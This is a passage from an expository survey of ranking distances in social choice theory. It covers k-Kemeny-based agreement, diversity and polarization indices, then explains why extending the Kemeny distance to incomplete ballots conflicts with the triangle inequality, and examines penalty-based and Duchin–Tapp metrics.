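| Uniformity | 0 | 9, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
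| Three camps (ABC, BCA, CAB) | 0.33 | 8, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The new indices do distinguish antagonism from uniformity. But in the last row, three camps, each in complete internal agreement, score lower on the polarization index than a uniformity election, which has no camps. The index measures only how well a split into two groups describes the voters, because Faliszewski and colleagues reserve "polarization" for two camps and call several separate camps "fragmentation".

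A value of P(E) between 0 and 1 does not by itself distinguish a small, radical minority from a mild but even split. Suppose the voters form two unanimous camps that disagree on d pairs, and the smaller camp contains a share s of the voters. Then κ₂ = 0 and κ₁ = s · n · d, so P(E) = 2sd/M. This gives 0.2 both for a 10% minority that reverses the majority's ranking and for two equal camps that disagree on a fifth of the pairs.

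The link between agreement and distance makes the relation to the older measure precise. If the majorities form no cycle, 1 − A(E) equals 2κ₁(E)/(nM), and therefore

P(E) = (1 − A(E)) − 2κ₂(E)/(n · M)

Polarization is the disagreement in the whole group minus the disagreement left after the best split into two subgroups. If every ranking matches one of two centres, no disagreement is left and the index equals the measure of Can and colleagues. For the uniformity election above, the disagreement is 1 and the remainder is 8/18, so the index is again 0.56.

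### Elections of different sizes

A polarization of 0.56 looks too high for a uniformity election, which has no opposing camps. Faliszewski and colleagues consider some polarization natural in such an election because every vote is matched by its reverse, but they also found that the polarization shrinks as candidates are added.

| Candidates | 3 | 8 | 20 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarization of uniformity | 0.56 | 0.232 | 0.13 | 0.054 | 0.024 |

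The first value is the one worked out above, and the others are theirs. The values fall because, with many candidates, almost all votes are about equally far from two opposite centres. If the centres are a ranking and its reverse, a vote's distances to them add up to M, so a vote at distance M/2 from one is no closer to the other. The distance from a random vote to a fixed ranking is M/2 on average, with a standard deviation of √(m(m − 1)(2m + 5)/72). This grows like m to the power 1.5, while M grows like m². With these centres, the index is roughly 0.53/√m, which is 0.053 for 100 candidates and 0.024 for 500.

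Polarization values are therefore hard to compare between elections with different numbers of candidates. Random rankings produce a value of 0.23 with 8 candidates, but with 100 candidates that value is more than four times the random level.

The diversity index has a more serious problem of scale, which its inventors acknowledge. It is always 1/2 for antagonism, but for uniformity it grows slightly faster than the number of candidates, so it has no fixed maximum. This happens because, with many candidates, κₖ stays close to nM/2 for small k. Each early term therefore adds nearly 1/(2k), and the sum of such terms grows with the logarithm of their number. There are m! possible rankings, and the logarithm of m! grows a little faster than m.

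Small electorates also can't reach the diversity index values of large ones. A full uniformity election with 8 candidates needs at least 40,320 voters, and even the most diverse election with far fewer voters has a much lower index. Faliszewski and colleagues say a more robust normalization is desirable. They think dividing by the highest possible value of the sum would be hard, and it would still leave the index sensitive to the number of voters.

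Faliszewski and colleagues changed the indices in their 2025 paper on elections of different sizes, which also adapts them to truncated ballots. They use only the first five k-Kemeny distances, give them equal weight, and choose the centres from the votes actually cast. Writing eₖ for the distance with this restriction, the new diversity index is

(2/5) · (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ + e₅) / (n · M)

The diversity index is 0 for identity and 1/5 for antagonism. For uniformity it is (2/5) · 19/18, or about 0.42, with three candidates, and it tends to 1 as candidates are added. Its proposers proved that the polarization index of uniformity tends to 0 as candidates are added. They concede that the definition of the diversity index may look ad hoc. They chose the number five in it because, in initial experiments, the resulting index captured the same notion as the older one and was fast to compute.

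### Computing k-Kemeny distances

Finding κ₁ means finding a Kemeny ranking, which is NP-hard, so k-Kemeny distances are also hard to compute in general. Faliszewski and colleagues start by observing that the task is a case of k-median, a well-studied problem in which a planner chooses k sites for facilities to minimize the total distance from clients to their nearest facility. Here the votes are the clients and the possible rankings are the sites. Good approximation methods exist for k-median, but their running time grows with the number of sites, and there are m! rankings.

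The way out is to allow only rankings that some voter cast. This costs at most a factor of 2, and the proof is a direct use of the triangle inequality. Take the best k centres without the restriction, and replace each centre r by the vote u closest to it. Consider any vote v whose nearest centre was r. Then

d(v, u) ≤ d(v, r) + d(r, u) ≤ 2 · d(v, r)

The first step is the triangle inequality. The second holds because u is the vote closest to r, so v is no closer. Replacing r with u therefore at most doubles each voter's distance, and so at most doubles the total.

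Choosing only among the cast votes can nearly double the total distance. Suppose there are 20 candidates and ten voters who all start from the same ranking. The first voter swaps the candidates in places 1 and 2, the second swaps those in places 3 and 4, and so on. The starting ranking is at distance 1 from every vote, for a total of 10. Any two votes are at distance 2 from each other, so every cast vote has a total of 18.

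With this restriction, any k-median method can be used, but its approximation factor doubles. The best known method at the time came within a factor of 2.7 of the optimum, which gives 5.4 here, but it is complicated to program. Faliszewski and colleagues used local search instead. It starts with k of the votes as centres, swaps a centre for another cast vote whenever that lowers the total distance, and stops when no swap helps. It is guaranteed only to come within a factor of 10 of the optimum, though such worst cases seem rare in practice.

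They compared it with a greedy method that adds one centre at a time without changing earlier choices. Both usually found the same distance, but the greedy total was 482 higher in one election with two large opposite camps and a few scattered votes. The greedy method first picked a vote in the middle, which is the best single centre, and then had only one centre left for the two camps. With 8 candidates and 96 voters, an error of 482 in κ₂ lowers the polarization index by 0.36, so a poor algorithm can greatly understate polarization in a highly polarized election.

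Faliszewski and colleagues proved that the problem remains NP-hard when the centres must be cast votes and k can be large. For small k, however, one can try every choice of centres. With 96 voters, there are 4,560 pairs of votes and about 61 million sets of five.

### A test on 292 elections

Do the indices behave as they should? Faliszewski and colleagues calculated them for 292 elections, each with 8 candidates and 96 voters. A few were the extreme elections and mixtures of them, and 24 drew their votes from real data, namely the Dublin North ballots (with the missing parts filled in), the sushi survey and a voting experiment in Grenoble. Most of the rest came from random procedures that researchers commonly use to simulate voters:

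- The Mallows model scatters votes around a central ranking.
- The urn model starts with one copy of every ranking in an urn. After each draw, the vote goes back with many extra copies, so early votes tend to repeat.
- Single-peaked models place the candidates on a line, such as left to right in politics. Each voter's top choices always form an unbroken stretch of the line.
- Euclidean models scatter voters and candidates as points in space, and each voter prefers nearer candidates.

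Because 96 voters can't cast all 40,320 rankings, uniformity was replaced with a sample of 96 votes in which each candidate takes each position 12 times.

They then measured the distance between each pair of elections by renaming the candidates and pairing up the voters in whichever way made the total Kemeny distance between paired votes smallest. Elections with a high agreement index tended to lie close to identity, those with a high diversity index close to the uniformity sample, and those with a high polarization index close to antagonism. The correlation between each index and the corresponding distance was stronger than −0.9. After some stretching and rotating, a plot of the elections by agreement and diversity alone looked much like a map drawn from all the distances between them.

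This is good evidence that three numbers summarize much of what the distance captures about an election's structure. It is weaker evidence that the numbers match what people mean by diversity or polarization, because both sides of the comparison are computed from the same distance. The individual cases are more helpful for judging that match.

Mallows elections moved from identity toward uniformity as the scatter increased, and strongly repetitive urn elections fell between identity and antagonism. With 1,000 voters and a common setting, an urn election has only about seven different votes on average, so a few large blocks of identical votes dominate. Of the two standard ways of simulating single-peaked votes, Conitzer's gave elections closer to antagonism and Walsh's gave elections closer to identity, as expected. Conitzer's method first picks the favourite at random, so with 8 candidates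 it produces one of the two extreme rankings, which run straight along the line from either end, a quarter of the time. Walsh's method makes all single-peaked rankings equally likely, so it produces the extremes only 1.5% of the time. The Irish elections landed between Mallows elections and Euclidean ones with many dimensions.

All the elections were the same size, so the test doesn't address the problems of scale described above. Faliszewski and colleagues expected their main conclusions to hold for other sizes but said that checking this required more computation than they could manage.

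### Diversity in restricted sets of rankings

In some settings not every ranking is plausible. *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues, 2025) applies the k-Kemeny distance to domains, which are sets of permitted rankings. It treats each domain as an election with one vote for each ranking in it.

The Kemeny ranking is easy to find for some restricted kinds of votes. Single-peaked votes never produce a majority cycle, so the majority order is a Kemeny ranking. Computing the k-Kemeny distance κ₂, however, is still NP-hard for single-peaked votes. The proof groups the candidates into couples. Every voter ranks the first couple above the second, the second above the third and so on, and chooses only the order within each couple. The candidates can be arranged on a line so that all these votes are single-peaked. Each vote is then a string of yes-or-no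 answers, one per couple, and the Kemeny distance between two votes is the number of answers on which they differ. Finding the best two centres means sorting the strings into two groups so that as few answers as possible differ from the group's majority answer, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

The task remains easy, however, for single-crossing votes, which can be arranged in a sequence so that each pair of candidates changes order at most once from one end to the other. Each vote then lies between those before and after it, in the sense of Kemeny's betweenness condition, so distances along the sequence add up and the task reduces to grouping points on a line.

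The 2025 paper ranks the domains by diversity without choosing weights, a choice it calls "not obvious". For each domain, it lists κ₁ to κ₈, divided by the number of votes, and counts one domain as more diverse than another if each of its values is at least as high. Some comparisons required judgement because neither domain met this condition. For 8 candidates, single-crossing domains ranked lowest, tied with the rankings that arise when voters and candidates are points on a line. Single-peaked rankings came just above them, and two-dimensional and three-dimensional Euclidean domains were higher.

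A little-used domain called caterpillar group-separable ranked highest. Its rankings are built by taking the candidates in a fixed order and putting each one in either the highest or the lowest place still free. With the order A, B, C, D, for example, putting A first, B last and C second leaves third place for D. With 8 candidates this yields 128 rankings, as many as there are single-peaked ones, but the caterpillar rankings are far more spread out. If diversity were measured by counting different rankings, the two domains would be equally diverse.

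The approach does not always give an answer. Single-peaked elections simulated by Conitzer's method had a higher κ₁ than those simulated by Walsh's method, but lower values of κₖ for larger k. The Walsh elections were judged more diverse and the Conitzer elections more polarized, because a high κ₁ followed by a steep drop gives a high polarization index.

### Alternatives to the k-Kemeny indices

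Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues (2026), in *Outer Diversity of Structured Domains*, propose a way around the choice of k. They draw a ranking at random from all possible ones and measure its distance to the nearest ranking in the domain. A diverse domain covers the space well, so this distance is small on average. The formula is

outer diversity = 1 − 2 · (average distance to the nearest ranking in the domain) / M

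Outer diversity is 0 for a domain with a single ranking and 1 for the domain of all rankings. It puts the domains in a similar order to k-Kemeny distances, with the caterpillar domain again first. According to *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (2026), the caterpillar domain's outer diversity is at least 1/2, so a random ranking is on average at most a quarter of the maximum distance from the domain.

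Outer diversity does not depend on how many voters hold each view, which is appropriate for a list of permitted rankings but not for an election. An antagonism election would have the same outer diversity as an election in which 99 people hold one view and one person holds the opposite. Ammann and Puppe (2025), in *Preference diversity*, instead measure diversity by how many attributes, such as "candidate c is on top", occur among the rankings. They too leave the frequency of each view mostly to future work.

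The idea of comparing one group with two also works without the Kemeny distance. In *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections*, Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2026) start from any index of agreement and define polarization as the gain in average agreement when the voters are split into two groups as well as possible. They define diversity as the disagreement that remains after splitting the voters into up to five groups. They study approval ballots, on which voters only say yes or no to each candidate. For rankings, applying their definition of polarization to the agreement index A(E) would give the 2023 polarization index, as long as there are no majority cycles.

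Most of the real approval elections they examined showed very little polarization and more diversity than agreement, though French presidential elections were relatively polarized. They also adapted outer diversity to approval elections to account for the number of voters with each view, but its values depended strongly on the size of the electorate, which they consider a major drawback. They leave measuring polarization among three or more camps for future work.

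## Why the distance does not carry over to incomplete preferences

Measures of agreement, diversity and polarization all start from the distance between two votes. To apply them to real ballots, we need a distance that also accepts incomplete rankings. Ideally it would meet five conditions:

- *Agreement with Kemeny.* On complete rankings it equals the Kemeny distance.
- *Metric.* It meets the three requirements for a metric, including the triangle inequality.
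- *Shared comparisons only.* It depends only on the pairs that both voters compared and on how each of them ordered those pairs.
- *Free silence.* Erasing an option from a ballot never moves that ballot farther from another one.
- *Computability.* A computer can work it out quickly, even for long ballots.

The third and fourth conditions express the neutral reading of a blank. A sushi respondent who never saw sea urchin has not disagreed with anyone about it, so it seems wrong to increase her distance from people who ranked it. Each condition is reasonable on its own, but no distance meets all five, because the metric condition conflicts with both the third and the fourth.

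### Counting only shared comparisons

Suppose three people answer a survey about A, B and C. One ranks them ABC and another CAB. The third sees only A and B, and puts A first. If the distance counts only disagreements over options that both people ranked, AB is at distance 0 from both ABC and CAB, since all three put A above B. But ABC and CAB disagree about A and C and about B and C, so the distance between them is 2. This violates the triangle inequality, which allows at most 0 + 0 = 0.

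Changing the formula cannot remove the two zeros if the distance still depends only on shared comparisons. The ballots AB and ABC share one comparison, A against B, and agree on it. Comparing AB with itself gives the same shared comparison and the same agreement, so the distance must be the same in both cases. A metric gives 0 when a ballot is compared with itself, so the distance between AB and ABC must also be 0. The free-silence condition leads to the same zeros, because ABC is at distance 0 from itself and erasing C from one copy must not increase that distance.

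The only fact about the Kemeny distance that the proof uses is that ABC and CAB are a positive distance apart. The proof therefore also applies to Spearman's footrule, to measures that give more weight to the top of the list, and to a version of the Kemeny distance that divides by the number of shared pairs, which puts ABC and CAB 2/3 apart instead of 2. Truncated ballots cause the same problem. With three candidates, a ballot that lists only A agrees with both ABC and ACB on every comparison it makes, yet ABC and ACB differ.

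Using a pseudodistance, which allows different ballots to be at distance zero, doesn't solve the problem. The triangle inequality would then also put ABC and CAB at distance zero. An empty ballot shares no comparisons with any other ballot, so it would put all the rankings in the election at distance zero from each other.

The triangle inequality fails only when the middle ballot lacks a comparison that both of the others made. If the middle ballot is complete, the inequality holds, because wherever two voters disagree, at least one of them also disagrees with the middle ballot. Two voters close to a complete compromise ranking are therefore close to each other.

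A less obvious version of the problem arises when the set of options changes from one comparison to the next. In *Comparing top k lists*, Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003) wanted to compare the first pages of results from different search engines. Nobody knows the full list of web pages, so they counted only options that appear on at least one of the two lists. Suppose the lists are AB, AC and CD, and a pair counts as half a reversal when one list orders it and the other mentions neither option. The distance from AB to AC is then 1 and from AC to CD it is 2, but from AB to CD it is 5, which violates the triangle inequality. If all four options count every time, with the unlisted ones tied last, the three distances are 2, 3 and 5, and the inequality holds with equality. Adding a penalty for missing preferences is therefore not enough if the penalty covers different options in each comparison.

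### The least that silence can cost

The second proof needs only two candidates and three ballots: AB, BA and an empty one. Renaming A as B and B as A turns AB into BA and leaves the empty ballot as it was. By neutrality, the empty ballot is therefore equally far from both. Call that distance x. The triangle inequality then gives

1 = d(AB, BA) ≤ d(AB, empty) + d(empty, BA) = 2x

so x is at least 1/2. Any neutral metric that agrees with the Kemeny distance must charge a voter who says nothing at least half as much as one who says the opposite. Without neutrality, the two distances could differ, but their average would still have to be at least 1/2.

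The argument extends to a ballot that leaves u candidates unlisted. Two completions that put those candidates in opposite orders are u(u − 1)/2 apart. The ballot is again equally far from both by neutrality, so it is at least u(u − 1)/4 from each. Under any neutral metric of this kind, a Meath voter who listed 3 of the 14 candidates is at least 27.5 from every voter who gave the same first three and ranked the rest, although none of them contradicts her ballot. The largest possible distance between two complete rankings of 14 candidates is 91.

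Metrics that extend the Kemeny distance do exist. Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations*, describe the classical one, which Kenneth Bogart introduced for partial orders in the 1970s. On the scale used here, it counts 1 for each reversed pair and 1/2 for each pair that only one of the two voters ordered. Like the Kemeny distance, it obeys the triangle inequality because it measures the difference between two sets of ordered pairs. In the survey example, AB is at distance 1 from both ABC and CAB, and these distances add up to exactly the 2 that the triangle inequality requires.

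*Metric geometry for ranking-based voting* (Duchin and Tapp, 2026) defines a metric for truncated ballots that treats unlisted candidates as tied for last. Its construction shows why the penalty for separating a tied pair can't be less than 1/2. Each possible ballot is a point in a network, and the distance between two ballots is the length of the shortest route between them. Swapping two neighbouring candidates is a step of length 1. Adding a name at the end of a ballot, or erasing the last one, is a step whose length is half the number of candidates unlisted on the longer ballot. With six candidates, the step from AB to ABC has length 3/2, because it separates C from three others. With four candidates, six swaps turn ABCD into its reverse, a route of length 6. Another route erases names until only A is left, adds D, swaps the two, erases A and then adds C and B. Its length is also 6. If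 the steps that add or erase names were any shorter, this second route would be shorter than 6, and ABCD and its reverse would be closer than their Kemeny distance.

So a distance can be a metric, agree with Kemeny and still be easy to compute. Bogart's distance meets all three conditions and takes only one pass through the pairs. Comparing two ballots only on the options they share meets every condition except being a metric. Computation is an obstacle mainly for some distances based on completions. For example, *Towards Case-Based Preference Elicitation* (2013) describes distances that compare each option's average position over all completions. Finding that average is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem.

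Nishimura and Ok argue that counting a missing comparison as half a reversal can make the distance too small. Suppose one person ranks four options ABCD, a second ranks them ADCB, and a third can't compare any of them. Bogart's metric puts both the second and the third at distance 3 from the first, but Nishimura and Ok think the third should be farther away. The four options form eleven menus of two or more, and the first two people choose differently from only four of them, while the third might choose anything from any menu. Nishimura and Ok's own measure adds up the differences in possible choices over all menus, which gives a distance of 8 for the second person and 17 for the third. It does not extend the Kemeny distance, because it gives more weight to swaps near the top. Their argument is persuasive if a missing comparison means indecision, but it has little force if the respondent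 never saw the options.

### The gap in Kemeny's conditions

Kemeny's conditions single out one distance on complete rankings, but they do not determine how much an uncompared pair should add to the distance between incomplete ones. This is because of the betweenness condition, under which a ranking lies between two others if, on every pair of options, it agrees with at least one of them or ties options that they put in opposite orders. The condition does not specify where an uncompared pair lies relative to a preference or a tie.

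Three ways of filling the gap all agree with the Kemeny distance on complete rankings and all obey the triangle inequality:

| How a pair enters the calculation | Silence to a preference | Silence to a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as a tie | 1/2 | 0 |
| A preference scores 1 in one direction, a tie 1/2 in both, silence 0 in both | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A preference is one ordered pair, a tie is two, silence is none | 1/2 | 1 |

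The last row extends the set form of the Kemeny distance in the most direct way, but the results are odd. Preferring A to B lies exactly halfway between having no view and declaring a tie, and the distance from no view to a tie is as large as a full reversal. The middle row is what Nishimura and Ok call the standard modification for preferences with ties. Other values are possible in the first column too. In an older scheme that treats "incomparable" as a separate relation, the distance between ordering a pair and having no view on it is 5/6 of a reversal, according to Yoo and colleagues.

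A unique distance therefore requires an added assumption. *Axiomatic Approach to Distance on Partial Orderings* (1986) restates betweenness for rankings that may leave out some pairs. *Information and preference in partial orders* (Cook, Kress and Seiford, 1986) proves that axioms similar to Kemeny and Snell's determine a single distance between partial rankings, which is equivalent to the Kemeny–Snell distance on weak rankings. *Axiomatic aggregation of incomplete rankings* (Moreno-Centeno and Escobedo, 2016) also proves that exactly one distance satisfies a set of natural axioms. That distance restricts both rankings to the options they share and divides by the number of shared pairs. It is not a metric, whereas the distance of Cook and colleagues is, so the two theorems establish different distances. A uniqueness proof therefore helps us choose a distance only if we already accept its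 assumption about missing comparisons.

Yoo and colleagues avoid the question by applying Kemeny's definition of betweenness and the triangle inequality only to the options that all three rankings include. In the survey example those are A and B, on which everyone agrees, so the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0 + 0 and places no limit on the distance between ABC and CAB.

### What is lost without the triangle inequality

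The loss is clearest in clustering. Suppose 50 voters rank ABC, 50 rank CAB, and one ranks only A and B, with A first. The two camps disagree on two of the three pairs, and with complete rankings as centres the polarization index is 0.66. Suppose that, to save computation, we instead choose the centres from the ballots cast and count only shared options. The ballot AB is then at distance 0 from all 101 voters, so a single centre fits everyone and the index falls to 0, hiding the two camps. With Bogart's metric, AB is at distance 1 from each of the other 100 voters and the index is 0.65.

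Requiring complete rankings as centres prevents this, but it doesn't restore the guarantees of the clustering algorithms. The approximation factors for k-median methods, such as the factor of 10 for local search, assume a metric. The proof for local search bounds a voter's distance to a new centre by the length of a path through other voters. A voter who ranked only A and B can be at distance 0 from two very different centres, so the path between those centres through her has length 0.

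Bogart's metric adds 1/2 for every pair a voter left uncompared. If the consensus must be a single strict ranking, this doesn't change which ranking is best, and neither does counting blanks as ties. Only the approximation guarantees differ, and the metric's can be nearly worthless. Suppose 100 people rank only A and B, all with A first. Under the metric, ABC has a total distance of 100 and BAC a total of 200, so BAC is within a factor of two of the minimum although it contradicts every voter. Without the added 1/2 per uncompared pair, the totals are 0 and 100.

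Researchers also use distances to draw maps on which each point is a whole election and similar elections lie close together. Points on a plane always obey the triangle inequality, so no map can show distances that violate it. Faliszewski and colleagues found such violations when they compared elections with different numbers of candidates. One natural method is to delete random candidates from the larger election until the sizes match, and take the average distance. They tested this method on the three-camp election with two votes each for ABC, BCA and CAB. Its distance is 8/9 from an election in which six voters rank three candidates identically, and 2/3 from one in which six voters rank two identically. But the two unanimous elections are at distance 0 from each other, so a map would have to put them at the same point, and that point would have to be both 8/9 and 2/3 away from the three-camp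 election. Violations were common in their experiments with elections of four and eight candidates.

The opposite method adds the missing candidates to the smaller election, tied at the bottom of every vote. This satisfies the triangle inequality, but the elections with fewer candidates then cluster together on the map, again because the distance increases for each pair of candidates that one vote ranks and the other leaves tied. For example, a unanimous election with four candidates is 3/14 away from a unanimous election with eight, although they differ only in the number of candidates. On this scale, 1 is the largest distance between complete elections.

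Part of the difficulty remains even when every vote is complete. Faliszewski and colleagues also proved that no distance can both equal the Kemeny-based one for elections of the same size and put any two elections of the same type (identity, antagonism or uniformity) at distance 0 from each other. The distance between antagonism and uniformity is 4/9 with three candidates and 11/18 with four. If elections of the same type were at distance 0 whatever their size, the triangle inequality would force these two distances to be equal. They left the search for a satisfying extension open and built their map on the indices of diversity, agreement and polarization instead.

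A metric that adds distance when a ballot leaves candidates unranked can still be useful in practice. Duchin and Tapp used theirs to group voters and candidates in more than 1,000 Scottish local elections. Their methods ignore party labels but overwhelmingly kept candidates of the same party together. This is encouraging for truncated ballots, although voters who list the same few candidates from one party would probably be grouped together under most distances.

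### Whether a weaker inequality is enough

One reply is that a distance need not satisfy the triangle inequality exactly. Fagin and colleagues require only that d(a, c) ≤ c₀ · (d(a, b) + d(b, c)) for some fixed constant c₀. Two voters close to the same compromise then can't be arbitrarily far apart. If each is within 4 of it and c₀ is 2, they are at most 16 apart, compared with 8 under the exact inequality.

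A weaker triangle inequality, which allows a constant factor, is enough for many purposes, but only if it holds for routes with any number of steps. Fagin and colleagues show why with the squared distance between points on a line from 0 to 1, which satisfies the inequality for two-step routes with a constant of 2. The squared distance from 0 to 1 is 1, but the squared distances of ten steps of 0.1 add up to only 0.1, and the sum approaches zero as the number of steps grows. A method that builds clusters by joining close neighbours could therefore link points that are far apart.

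"Comparing Top k Lists" proves that if the distance between two lists is never more than a constant times the total distance along any route between them through other lists, it stays within that constant factor of some metric. An algorithm with a guarantee for the metric then has one for the original distance, weaker by the same factor. The paper's measures for search results meet this condition, including one that adds no penalty when one list orders two options and the other mentions neither. That measure still penalizes some omissions because it assumes that every listed option beats every unlisted one.

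A distance based only on shared comparisons violates the weaker inequality too. In the survey example, the inequality would require 2 ≤ c₀ · (0 + 0), which is false for every constant c₀. In the second proof, the requirement for two candidates becomes 1 ≤ 2c₀x, so the penalty x for a missing comparison must be at least 1/(2c₀). Setting c₀ = 2 lowers this minimum from half a reversal to a quarter, but no constant lowers it to zero.

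## Giving a missing comparison a fixed cost

To remain a metric, a distance has to grow when one voter orders a pair of options and the other does not. The simplest approach is to add the same amount every time. Fagin and colleagues do this with a single number, the penalty p. Bansal and Fernández-Baca (2008), in *Computing Distances Between Partial Rankings*, give the definition for rankings that place the same options and may contain ties:

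K⁽ᵖ⁾ = (pairs in opposite order) + p · (pairs tied in exactly one of the rankings)

At p = 1/2 this is the Kemeny distance. The formula also applies to truncated ballots if unranked candidates are treated as tied for last. With five candidates A to E, the ballots ABC and AE from the first section rank two pairs in opposite orders (B–E and C–E). Four other pairs (B–C, B–D, C–D and D–E) are ordered on one ballot and tied on the other. The distance is therefore 2 + 4p, which is 4 at p = 1/2.

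A computer can find this number without checking every pair. It can count the one-sided ties from the sizes of the tied groups alone. The ballot AE ties B, C and D, which makes three pairs, and ABC orders all of them. ABC ties D and E, which makes one pair, and AE orders it. To count the reversals, Bansal and Fernández-Baca sort one ranking into the order of the other and count how many options each one passes. The running time depends mainly on the number of options and only weakly on the number of tied groups. A ballot with three names has four groups, however many candidates are standing, so the method is especially fast for short ballots.

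### The size of the penalty

Fagin and several coauthors later worked out which values of the penalty p give a metric. Nigam, Springael and Sörensen (2026) summarize the result in *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings*. The distance is a metric for p from 1/2 to 1, a near metric for p between 0 and 1/2, and not a metric at p = 0.

The threshold of 1/2 is the minimum derived in the previous section for an empty ballot, and the same argument applies to a tie. The triangle inequality would also hold for penalties above 1, but a tie would then count as a greater disagreement than a reversal. At p = 0, the ranking that ties everything is at distance 0 from every vote, so if the consensus may contain ties, this uninformative ranking always minimizes the total distance.

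A near metric satisfies the previous section's weaker triangle inequality, with its constant factor c, for routes with any number of steps. For the penalty distance, c can be 1/(2p). Lowering the penalty from 1/2 to p does not change the contribution of reversals and multiplies that of ties by 2p, so K⁽ᵖ⁾ always lies between 2p times the Kemeny distance and the Kemeny distance itself. At p = 1/4, the two distances differ by at most a factor of 2. At p = 0.01, they can differ by a factor of 50, so calling the penalty distance a near metric means little.

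Fagin and colleagues prove that every near metric stays close to a true metric in this way by replacing each distance with the length of the shortest route between the two lists, either directly or through other lists. The new distance obeys the triangle inequality because joining two shortest routes gives a route at least as long as the shortest one between its endpoints. The new distance is at most the original and at least 1/c times the original.

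This closeness makes approximation possible. Suppose we want the consensus with the smallest total distance at p = 1/4, but have a method only for the Kemeny distance. Let r be the ranking this method finds and s the one we wanted. The total for r at p = 1/4 is at most r's Kemeny total, which is at most the Kemeny total of s, which is at most twice the total for s at p = 1/4. So r is within a factor of 2 of the best possible. Fagin and colleagues apply the same argument to Spearman's footrule. A computer can quickly find the ranking with the smallest total footrule distance by matching options to positions, and that ranking is within a constant factor of the best for every distance in the same family. *Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties* extends the approach to rankings with ties, again by proving that several metrics are within constant multiples of each other.

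Nigam and colleagues, who look for the fair ranking closest to a given consensus with ties, follow earlier work in setting p = 1 instead of 1/2. This makes ties rarer in a consensus. Suppose five voters put B above C, three put C above B and four tie them. At p = 1/2, a tie adds 4 to the total distance and putting B above C adds 5, so the tie is better. At p = 1, a tie adds 8 and putting B above C adds 7, so B goes above C.

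A penalty of 1 works badly for truncated ballots. Suppose there are 14 candidates and a voter lists only A. Any complete ballot with A on top orders 78 pairs that she leaves tied. At p = 1 her distance from it is 78, the same as between two complete ballots that both start with A and rank the other 13 candidates in opposite orders. At p = 1/2 it is 39, which is still large for two ballots that don't contradict each other.

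### Lists drawn from different items

The formula so far needs a fixed set of options. The full set is unknown for search results, so Fagin and colleagues defined the penalty using only items that appear on at least one of the two lists.

| Where the items X and Y appear | Amount added |
|---|---|
| Both items on both lists | 0 if the order is the same, 1 if it is opposite |
| Both items on one list, only X on the other | 0 if the list with both puts X first, 1 if it puts Y first |
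| Only X on one list, only Y on the other | 1 |
| Both items on one list, neither on the other | p |

For ABC and AE this gives 2 + p, or 2.5 at p = 1/2. This is less than the tied-last distance of 4 because D no longer counts. Under the tied-last formula, D and every other candidate whom neither voter mentions each take part in three one-sided ties. If the same two ballots came from a contest with 14 candidates, like the one in Meath, their tied-last distance would be 17.5. That distance makes sense if the first voter really prefers B and C to ten more rivals, but less sense if she has never heard of them.

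Ignoring unmentioned items breaks the triangle inequality for every value of p. In the previous section's example, AB is 4 + 2p from CD, but the route through AC has length 3. The distance is still a near metric, even at p = 0, because Fagin and colleagues compare lists of equal length. Two different lists of the same length always conflict on at least one pair of items, either because they order the same items differently or because each has an item that the other lacks.

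The search-engine formula loses this protection when applied to elections, because ballots vary in length. With the table above, the ballot A is at distance 0 from both AB and AC for any p, because A comes first on all three. But AB and AC are at distance 1 from each other, so no constant factor can repair the triangle inequality.

### Ballots as points and as a network

Duchin and Tapp keep the fixed set of candidates and the penalty of 1/2, and describe the resulting distance in two ways. In the first, each ballot is a list of numbers, one for each pair of candidates. The number is 1 if the ballot favours the candidate who comes earlier in the alphabet, −1 if it favours the other, and 0 if it ties them.

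| Ballot | AB | AC | AD | AE | BC | BD | BE | CD | CE | DE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, or half the L1 distance. Here the differences in the last six columns are 1, 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1, so the distance is 8/2 = 4. Because every ballot becomes a point in the same space, analysts can use standard methods for clustering points.

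The other description is the network introduced in the previous section, where a swap of neighbours has length 1 and adding or erasing a final name has length half the number of candidates left unlisted on the longer ballot. A shortest route from ABC to AE first adds the name that only the other ballot mentions, then swaps, then erases:

| Step | Length | Pairs that change |
|---|---|---|
| ABC to ABCE | 1/2 | E moves above D |
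| ABCE to ABEC | 1 | E passes C |
| ABEC to AEBC | 1 | E passes B |
| AEBC to AEB | 1/2 | C and D become tied |
| AEB to AE | 1 | B becomes tied with C and D |

The total is again 4. Duchin and Tapp prove that the same method works for any two ballots. The swaps account for the reversed pairs, and the added and erased names account for the one-sided ties. No route can be shorter, because the length of each step equals the L1 distance between the ballots it connects, and the L1 distance satisfies the triangle inequality.

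The result is interesting only because this network has few links, since any finite set of distances can be drawn as a network by linking every pair of points directly. With five candidates there are 206 different ballots, counting the empty one and treating a ballot with four names as complete. Linking every pair would take 21,115 links. Duchin and Tapp's network has 515, because each ballot has five neighbours. The distance between two ballots is therefore the total length of the small edits that separate them, which gives a distance of 4 a concrete meaning.

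### Points for candidates nobody listed

Duchin and Tapp build a parallel distance from positions instead of pairs. With m candidates, first place earns m − 1 points, second place m − 2, and so on, as in the Borda count. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in points, which on complete rankings is half of Spearman's footrule. Truncated ballots require a rule for scoring unlisted candidates. The pessimistic convention gives them no points, while the averaged convention divides the remaining points equally among them.

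| Ballot and convention | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, pessimistic | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| AE, pessimistic | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| ABC, averaged | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AE, averaged | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The distance is 4 under the pessimistic convention and 3 under the averaged one. Duchin and Tapp choose the pessimistic convention because only it fits a network of small edits, which includes one extra kind of link for swapping candidates who are not neighbours.

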